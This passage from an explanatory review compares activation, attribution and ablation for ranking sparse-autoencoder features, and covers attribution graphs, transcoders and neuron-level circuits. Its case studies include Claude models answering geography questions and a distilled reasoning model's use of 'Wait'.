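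This study seems to be the first to compare the two rankings, although attribution scores for features are slightly older. The March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied them to an 18-layer model and the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers scored the features at the token "Jordan" by their effect on the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf". The score was clearly the highest for a feature that responds to words such as "layup" and "point guard". When Babe Ruth and Serena Williams replaced Jordan in the prompt, the top features responded to baseball and tennis, respectively.

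Some features that respond to the ends of names also had high attribution scores for Jordan and Ruth, but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model links tennis to "Serena" alone but needs the full name to identify the sport of Jordan or Ruth. To test this, they replaced the surnames of a few athletes with "Smith". The model's prediction stayed the same for exactly the athletes whose surname feature had low attribution, and got worse for the others. The work did not include a ranking of features by activation. Anthropic asked readers to treat it like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

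Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3 Sonnet as retired on 21 July 2025 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers could not have checked the rankings even before it was retired.

Both case studies use the smallest of the three dictionaries, which has about one million features. Templeton and colleagues found that a single "San Francisco" feature in this dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. If the features below split in the same way, a larger dictionary would divide each one's effect among several features, and the ranking could change.

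### Why John feels sad

The first prompt is `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`. The output to explain is the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". To choose between them, the model has to interpret the quotation, work out John's state of mind and turn that into a word for a feeling.

Attribution and ablation rank the same two features highest. One responds to people who want to be alone or need time to themselves, and is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief, and is active on "John feels". Nothing in the prompt mentions sadness, so this feature's activity suggests the model had already begun to infer John's mood by its middle layer.

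Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model has only partially predicted a sentiment by the middle layer, and that later layers will do more with the content of John's statement. The model has already calculated both features by this layer, so resetting the one for wanting to be alone leaves the sadness feature there unchanged. If the later layers used only the sadness feature, this ablation would not affect the choice between "sad" and "happy". But it has one of the two largest effects, so the later layers must still be using the information about wanting to be alone.

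The attribution scores don't show how the later layers use the information that John wants to be alone. Those layers may infer his mood from it, or they may simply contain a learned association between wanting to be alone and the word "sad".

Ranking features by average activation is less helpful than ranking them by attribution. Several of the most active features respond to the start-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before the text. With these left out of the comparison, the feature for wanting to be alone comes first, as it does by attribution. The next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The sadness feature is not among the top three.

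The feature for "be" explains little about whether John feels sad or happy, because it is active in hopeful sentences as well as gloomy ones. The passages that activate it most include some about people who want to be a doctor or a hero.

The feature for the word "alone" is harder to dismiss, because several of the passages that activate it most are unhappy song lyrics, and an analyst could reasonably expect it to make "sad" more likely. Yet ablating it had less effect than ablating either of the top two features. Perhaps the feature for wanting to be alone carries the same information in a more specific form. The two may also partly duplicate each other, in which case ablating them one at a time would understate the influence of both.

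Averaging activation over the whole prompt may explain part of the disagreement. The sadness feature is active only on the last two words, so its average is low. Ranking features by activation at the final token, where the model makes its prediction, might have placed it higher. Ablation, by contrast, gives a separate result for each position. In both case studies, the features' effects were concentrated on some of the tokens where they were active.

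### The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played

The second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", takes more steps. Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the model has to get from his name to California and from California to Sacramento. The comparison token is "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

The same five features rank highest by ablation and by attribution, though in a different order. The table lists them with examples of the text that activates them most.

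| Feature | Text that activates it | Does the prompt mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | Headlines about his interest in technology companies | Yes |
| California | Remarks about the state, mostly after its name has appeared | No |
| Capitals | Questions and facts about capital cities | Yes |
| Los Angeles | Local phone numbers and university web addresses | No |
| Los Angeles Lakers | Basketball results and talk about the team | No |

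Three of the five features represent things the prompt never mentions. One would expect to find them if the model worked out the team, the city and the state on the way to its answer. All three rank low by activation: the Lakers feature is 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd.

Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution are also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. Three of the top five features by ablation are missing from the ten most active, so an analyst who read only those ten would have found at most two of the five features in the table.

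Activation still identifies the features with the largest effects better than chance. At least 162 features were active on the prompt, because the Los Angeles feature ranked 162nd. If activation were unrelated to effect, the ten most active features would on average include at most $10 \times 10/162$, or about 0.6, of the ten with the largest effects. The actual number, three, is about five times that. Some relationship is expected, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing and a stronger activation contributes more to the input of later layers.

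The comparison also favours attribution by design, because attribution estimates the ablation effect. An overlap of eight out of ten therefore mainly shows that the estimate was good on this prompt, consistent with the correlation of about 0.8 between attribution and ablation across the two case studies. The features attribution found also make sense as steps towards the answer, which strengthens the case for it because the formula does not guarantee this.

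Sacramento and Albany are both state capitals, yet ablating the capitals feature changes how strongly the model predicts one over the other. The feature must therefore promote Sacramento over Albany on this prompt, presumably because later layers combine it with the information about California. If so, the middle layer still represents the state and the request for a capital separately.

### Why the strongest features often explain little

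Templeton and colleagues also found activation to be a limited guide when they searched for features related to a concept. The most active features on a prompt often reflected its syntax, punctuation or individual words. One remedy was to use several prompts on the same subject and keep only the features active on all of them. They often added prompts on other subjects and removed any feature that was also active on those.

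This filtering makes activation much more useful for finding a concept, but it doesn't select for influence on the next token. A Lakers feature would pass a filter made of prompts about the Lakers even if it had no effect on the model's prediction of "Sacramento".

Activation works well without any filter for some purposes, such as describing what the model represents at a given word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the largest dictionary is the one for that bridge. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks. The Kobe Bryant prompt is harder because the analyst is looking for things the text doesn't mention.

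The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes features as both "representations" with respect to the input and "actions" with respect to the output. In these terms, activation measures only the representation, while attribution takes both into account.

The same note proposes training SAEs with two added penalties. One is on the features' attributions, so that few features affect the model's loss, and the other is on any attribution left in the reconstruction error. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive. If the method worked on larger models, it could narrow the gap between the two rankings, because an SAE trained this way would be less likely to split an influence among many features.

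Templeton and colleagues also preferred attribution because an attribution score applies to one prompt and ignores every feature that is inactive on it. A researcher can instead look for connections between features in the model's weights, without any prompt. But features overlap, so some of these connections may be interference rather than part of a useful computation.

### A question about the team's rival

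A sceptic could say that any mention of Kobe Bryant activates a whole group of features, any of which might affect the output indirectly. The California feature would then score high because it is related to Bryant rather than because the question is about a state.

To test this, Templeton and colleagues kept Kobe Bryant in the prompt but changed what the model had to predict: "The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball is the". The expected answer is the Boston Celtics, so they measured the features' effects on the prediction of "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

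This pattern is expected if the scores depend on the question. Both questions require the model to identify Bryant's team, but only the one about the capital requires a state. The result shows that the California feature does not matter for every question about Bryant. It also makes the role of the Lakers feature more specific, since that feature keeps its influence when the question still depends on the team but the answer is no longer in California.

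The control tests attribution less directly. Templeton and colleagues introduce it to check whether attribution identifies the relevant features, but the results they describe are ablation effects. The conclusion about attribution therefore relies on the agreement between the attribution and ablation scores.

The rival-team prompt also leaves open a simpler explanation of the original result. The California feature might raise "Sacramento" above "Albany" just because Sacramento is in California, whether or not the question asks for a capital. The prompt can't test this because its answer is "Boston". The influence of the capitals feature is some evidence against this explanation. A more direct test would still mention Bryant and compare "Sacramento" with "Albany", but ask for something other than a capital.

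### A feature for addition

Another example from the same study combines activation, attribution and steering. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on a function's name in code when the function adds numbers. For example, it is active on "bar" when "bar" adds but not when it multiplies. It is also active on "bar" when "bar" only calls another function that does the adding.

These observations show what the feature responds to, but the model might not use it. When the researchers asked the model to execute code with an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the highest attribution. They then forced the feature to be active on code that contained no addition, and the model behaved as if it had to add.

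The three findings support one another. Activation gives the feature a plausible name, attribution indicates that it contributed to a particular answer, and steering shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour in the way the name suggests. Templeton and colleagues don't compare the feature's attribution with its rank by activation, so the example doesn't help to decide which ranking would have found it sooner. (They also used attribution to look for features behind the model's refusals of harmful requests.)

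### How far the two prompts can be trusted

Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example" and describe two ways in which the method was less successful.

One limitation is that the results depend on the comparison token. With some alternatives to "Albany", both attribution and ablation identified the broad trivia and geography features described earlier. If those features only push the model to name a city, they contribute to the prediction but don't explain why the city is Sacramento. Agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out this problem, because both measure effects on the output that the analyst chose.

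The case studies are also limited to the middle layer, where some prompts yielded mainly features for the input or the upcoming word. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the interesting steps happened in other layers, and mention preliminary results in which SAEs at earlier or later layers revealed intermediate steps of other computations.

Another plausible explanation is that the dictionary lacked features for the intermediate steps, just as the largest dictionary lacked features for many London boroughs. The analysis would then have missed these steps even if they took place in the middle layer. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to analyse the same prompts at several layers and with dictionaries of different sizes.

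The two prompts disprove the general rule that the most active features drive the next token, because the features for the Lakers, Los Angeles and California drove it without being among the most active. They also show that attribution can reveal unstated intermediate steps in a large commercial model, which was not obvious from work on smaller models.

These case studies are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because Templeton and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried before choosing these. The overlaps of three and eight out of ten come from a single prompt that they selected because it worked well, and a typical prompt may show a smaller gap. The John prompt is a milder case, because activation and attribution agree on its top feature once the start-of-sequence features are excluded.

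### Which step came first

The attribution scores on the Kobe Bryant prompt don't show whether the features form a chain from the player to the team, the city, the state and the capital. All five features belong to the same layer, and each score measures a feature's influence on the final output, not on the other four. By the middle layer, the model might have inferred California from the Lakers, from Los Angeles or directly from Bryant's name.

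Ablation at this layer also can't show which step led to which. Removing the Lakers feature there leaves the California feature unchanged, even if earlier layers used information about the team to work out the state. To find out, researchers have to connect features across layers. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes later work that did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a similar prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

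## Attribution graphs that trace features across layers

Attribution scores at one layer don't connect features to one another, so they didn't show how Claude 3 Sonnet inferred California in the Kobe Bryant prompt. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), features at many layers often drive a behaviour together, so a dictionary for one layer would miss some of them.

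An attribution graph is a diagram of the active features in every layer for a single prompt. Each link shows how much one feature contributed to another. An analyst can trace a "California" feature back to the words of the prompt by following the links that lead into it, then the links into those features, and so on. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the method that Anthropic uses.

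### Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders

One could train an SAE at every layer and use gradients to link the features of one layer to those of the next. But the path between them would usually run through an MLP layer, which is nonlinear, so the gradients would be subject to the same saturation errors as any other attribution score.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It takes the same input vector and reproduces the layer's output as a sum of a few active features. The nonlinear step now happens inside each feature, when the feature switches on or stays off. Each feature's contribution to the next is linear, apart from the effects of attention and normalisation (which rescales vectors before each layer).

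Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\sum_i f_i^{k}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\,k\to\ell},$$

where $f_i^k$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $k$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{\,k\to\ell}$ is the direction it adds at layer $\ell$. The encoder resembles that of an SAE, but with a learned threshold: a feature whose input is below the threshold has an activation of zero.

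A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a chain of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1.

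The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its reconstruction error is about 22%. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and its error is about 11.5%. When this second transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard, and the original model got them right with less than 80% confidence.

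A replacement model that changes half the predictions can't explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which restore whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also run the original model on the prompt and freeze the normalisation divisors and the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one, at their values from that run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

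### How activation enters the graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, the link from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether they stay at one position or pass through attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer). Adding up all the links into a feature gives its total input:

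$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

This is the same attribution formula, activation times gradient, but the output being explained is the input of a later feature. Links into the output tokens are calculated the same way. The gradient between features is constant, so the result is exact for direct links as long as the frozen parts stay frozen.

A link does not give the exact effect of removing its source if the removal takes the feature below its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 5 receives 4 from each of two sources. Its input is 8, and each link correctly accounts for half of it. But removing either source leaves an input of 4, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely. The effect of removing one source is twice as large as the contribution shown by its link.

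Activation is a factor in every link, so a feature with a large weight can still have a weak link if it is barely active on the prompt. Activation also largely determines each node's name, although for features in late layers Ameisen and colleagues also look at the tokens a feature promotes. A wrong name can completely change the explanation a reader takes from the graph, even though the graph's numbers stay the same.

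The researchers checked their feature names on arithmetic by recording each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes. For example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it represented sums ending in 5. Names are probably even less reliable for features that can't be tested this thoroughly, such as those related to refusals. The earlier warning about names and weak activations also applies here.

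### Pruning a graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output tokens along all paths. They take the absolute value of every link and divide it by the total for all links into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

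$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots,$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ covers paths with one link, $\mathbf{A}^2$ paths with two links, and so on.

For example, suppose the logit of "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a feature that promotes "Austin" and 10% directly from a Texas feature. If the Texas feature also supplies half the input of the "Austin" feature, its influence is $0.1 + 0.6\times 0.5 = 0.4$. Counting only direct links would give 0.1. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature can also have a large influence by working against the output, so one still has to look at the signs of its links.

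By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This usually leaves about one node in ten and one link in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and the graph scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the important nodes' input it still accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

Pruned graphs are often still too large to understand, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method good enough for all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in published case studies therefore involve a good deal of judgement.

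Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, free software that lets anyone build such graphs for open models. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and runs on the Neuronpedia website as well. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. Users can choose to explain a logit difference instead, and this choice matters as much as it does in a single-layer ranking.

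### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

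In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both contribute to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning, so the steps through Texas are only part of the explanation.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model and measured how the other groups changed. They had chosen and named the groups beforehand.

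| Inhibited group | Features that weakened | Features that hardly changed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "say a capital" | Capitals of other states |
| Capital | "say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas | Not described here |
| "Say a capital" | Not described here | Not described here | Words other than capitals |

The separation between the two lines is what the graph predicts, and the changes in the model's answers fit the names of the groups.

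Lindsey and colleagues got more specific evidence by swapping features. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and used it to find the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Random damage to the model could easily stop it from answering "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it answer with the capital of the state whose features they had activated. Swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed stronger activation.

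These experiments are closer to steering than to ablation, because the researchers inhibit a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Setting them to zero often changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each intervention captures only part of a mechanism. The results are therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for the size of any link.

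Some of the agreement is also automatic. If a graph contains a direct link from one feature to another, inhibiting the first almost has to weaken the second, because the experiment uses the same weights and frozen attention as the graph. Effects further along a path, especially on the model's answer, are a better test of the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as successes and estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

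### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait". In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) found little sign that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes "Wait" because it has detected a possible mistake. This model was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of a larger reasoning model.

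Their transcoders learn only the difference between the MLP layers of the two models. Every feature in the graph therefore represents something reasoning training changed, and these features affect one another through the computation that existed before that training.

In the main example, the model had spent about 1,100 tokens on a competition problem and correctly concluded that the answer was 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait". The features that contributed most to this prediction directly promote "Wait" and similar words. Alone, they explain very little, just as a feature for writing "Austin" would explain little about why a model wrote "Austin".

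The links into these features, which are more informative, came from features active only on formatting tokens in the prompt and directly from the tokens of the text. Earlier words of hesitation also contributed to "Wait". The number 70 did not contribute meaningfully, and the graph contained no new features for checking an answer or expressing uncertainty.

Hu and colleagues then looked for both groups of features across the whole dictionary. They found 4,812 that promote words such as "wait" or "hmm" and 811 that respond to formatting, which together make up 2.4% of the total. Removing or adding them had these effects:

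| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| With all the learned features | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| With only the formatting features | 0.2 |
| With only the hesitation features | 1.5 |
| With only these two groups | 8.2 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. The last three rows are better evidence for the graph, because the two groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A link between the groups would produce this pattern.

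Removing both groups also cut the average response from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Much of the hesitation apparently didn't improve the answers, but some of it may have helped on the hardest problems.

The graph shows no contribution from "70", but the model may still have checked its answer. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it would miss a check that worked by changing which tokens the model attends to.

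### How the model decides where to look

Frozen attention is a serious limitation because the most interesting part of the model's computation is sometimes in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. In small models, a known mechanism finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed.

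Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but omitted the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. They then found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. Standard interventions can miss the same step because they also keep the attention patterns frozen.

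One remedy is to attribute the attention scores themselves. An attention head compares a vector from the current position with one from an earlier position, and the resulting score determines how much information it brings forward. Leaving aside normalisation and reconstruction error, the score is approximately

$$S \approx \sum_i\sum_j f_i\,f_j\,(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot(\mathbf{K}\mathbf{d}_j),$$

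where $i$ runs over the features at the current position, $j$ runs over those at the earlier one, and $\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ are weight matrices of the head. Each term belongs to a pair of features and contains both activations. In the multiple-choice example, a pair might consist of a feature for needing an answer and a feature for a correct one.

The number of feature pairs grows quickly, reaching 10,000 for one head and one pair of positions when each position has 100 active features. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share a task, so studying them one by one could be misleading. They suggest training sparse dictionaries for attention layers. Hanna and colleagues cite later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds SAEs for attention or the residual stream.

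### Features that something else switched off

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they miss cases where the model's answer depends on a feature staying inactive. Attribution scores have the same limitation when the reference value is zero, because an inactive feature then gets a score of zero.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default in conversations with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these default features further.

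When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". A graph of that reply would show the features for Jordan and basketball, but it could easily leave out this suppression, without which the model wouldn't have answered.

Interventions support this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But the circuit is probably incomplete, because activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most effects required intervention strengths well above the original activations.

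The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Inhibiting these features strongly enough led the model to refuse.

The researchers found the suppressed group by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and keeping features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works if the analyst already has a suitable comparison in mind. Otherwise, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

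### Errors and differences from the original model

Error nodes have links going out but none coming in, so any path traced backward ends when it reaches one. This can make a graph useless. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

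Larger dictionaries help, but with diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues avoid error nodes by generating the text they explain with the replacement model. The graph is complete for that text, but it explains the replacement model, so researchers have to check separately that the original model behaves the same way. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the hesitation and formatting features in the original reasoning model, its responses also became shorter, with a slight loss of accuracy.

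The replacement may also compute the right result in a different way from the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the graph from separate transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder omits this reinforcement. If it happens in the original model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

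Ameisen and colleagues measured how the replacement model differs from the original model by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so we can be less confident in long paths than in short ones.

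Hu and colleagues addressed this in training by adding a penalty for changes in the output when some layers come from the replacement model and the rest from the original. Without the penalty, the replacement's internal vectors still closely matched the original's, but mixing layers from the two models disturbed the output much more. A close match between vectors is therefore not enough to show that two models work the same way.

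### Testing whether graphs find the right features

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablation on 20 prompts. A feature's influence along all paths best predicted its effect on the output, followed by its direct link to the output and then its activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72. Both results support using the graph over a list of the most active features, although the sample was small and the ablations kept the attention patterns frozen.

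*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested an indirect path more closely. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", which fits the upcoming word "accountant". In the paper's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected prompts where the right article was "a".

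The features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly. To check, the researchers strengthened or removed these features while holding all others fixed, which blocks indirect effects. The effect on "an" became much weaker. This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a purely direct effect would not have weakened.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared two graphs for the same prompt, one explaining the next token and the other explaining the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal vectors. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the graphs.

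In Google's Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and left the score nearly unchanged at 101.8. Across the four concepts tested, removing this second group of features changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases.

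The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the features specific to that concept changed the token in 25% of cases in Gemma and had almost no effect on the concept score in Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment also removed whole sets of features at once, so it shows that the graphs found important features but doesn't test the individual links. Still, the toxicity result shows that a feature can matter a great deal to how the model represents toxic text and have no effect on the next word, so activation could be very misleading on such a prompt.

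### Ordinary neurons instead of learned features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question the assumption behind all these methods that researchers need to train a dictionary first. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are", and found that about 200 MLP neurons accounted for the behaviour almost perfectly.

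To measure faithfulness, their main metric, they replace every activation outside the chosen set with its average and record the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. A score of 1 means the set preserves the full model's result, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every activation replaced by its average. In the reverse test, removing the 200 neurons almost eliminated the behaviour. SAE features needed sets of about the same size.

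Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because many of them treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, although that vector mixes the neurons together. Using the values inside the layer, before this mixing, made the sets about 100 times smaller.

A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. Like an attribution graph, it freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. It also treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant in the neuron's nonlinear function, $x\,\sigma(x)$. The slope is then the function's output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and the current value, so for this step the method gives the same answer as integrated gradients from zero. It needs a single backward pass for the whole model, whereas their version of integrated gradients took ten.

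Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with the chat version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

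Learned features therefore seem less necessary for finding what caused a prediction than researchers had assumed. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The case for learned features now depends more on whether they are easier to understand, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues used automated scores and found their features more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team tested only neurons above an activation threshold and did not run the same attribution method on ordinary neurons. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

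Activation is also less useful for ranking neurons than for ranking SAE features. An SAE feature is usually at zero, so a positive activation is a sign that something is present. Hanna and colleagues point out that neurons are often nonzero, which makes it hard to say when one is really active. Analysts who work with neurons therefore have to rely more on attribution to choose which ones to examine.

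## Experiments that check the scores against ablation

Researchers judge the other scores against ablation. The case studies of Claude 3 Sonnet favoured attribution, but they covered very few prompts. Larger comparisons have since found that attribution usually predicts the direction of an ablation's effect correctly. Its estimates of the effect's size are excellent in some models and only moderately accurate in others.

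### Early comparisons

Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between attribution and ablation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Here that share is about 64%, so about a third of the variation in ablation effects is unexplained.

Marks and colleagues compared attribution scores with ablation in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, using dictionaries they had trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Attribution was accurate for most features and for the reconstruction errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients made the estimates there much more accurate, so the researchers used it for their main experiments. This pattern makes sense because a change in an early layer passes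 through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output, and saturation at any of them can flatten the gradient.

They also tested whole sets of features selected this way, on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance with everything else in the later layers set to its average value. Removing only a few of them eliminated that performance. Both results would be very unlikely if the features selected by score were often irrelevant.

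Syed and colleagues reported the least favourable early result. They scored the links between whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than SAE features. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, attribution accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution overestimated the effects by about a factor of two.

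The slope is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and two scores with the same spread and that correlation would give a slope of 0.52 even if neither was systematically too large. But Syed and colleagues also checked the links with the most extreme scores directly, by gradually changing each link's value from the original to the replacement. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the tangent did overestimate the effect for these links.

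On two of three tasks, attribution was still better than a slower method based on real interventions at finding the links that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Rough estimates can be enough to separate important links from unimportant ones. The poor fit may also be weak evidence about SAE features, because replacing everything that one attention head sends to another is usually a bigger change than resetting one feature, and the error of a tangent approximation grows with the size of the change.

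### Two parts of an average attribution

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, made the largest of these comparisons. They begin with what happens when an analyst averages attribution over many prompts. Write $s_i = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ for the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$. At one token position, the average attribution is then

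$$\mathbb{E}[f_i\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}[f_i]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] + \mathrm{cov}(f_i, s_i),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. The first term multiplies the feature's average activation by the average slope. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the feature on prompts where the feature is more active. For a whole prompt, one adds up both terms over all positions. (Guo and colleagues put a minus sign in front of each term, because they predict the change in the output when the feature is removed.)

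An invented example shows how much the second term can matter. A feature has an activation of 8 on one prompt, where the slope is 1, and is inactive on three others, where the slope is −1. Its attribution is 8 on the first prompt and 0 on the rest, so its average attribution is 2. Its average activation is also 2, but the average slope is −0.5, so the product of these two averages is −1. The covariance is the difference, 3. Someone who knew only the average activation and slope would conclude that the feature lowers the output, although it raises the output every time it is active.

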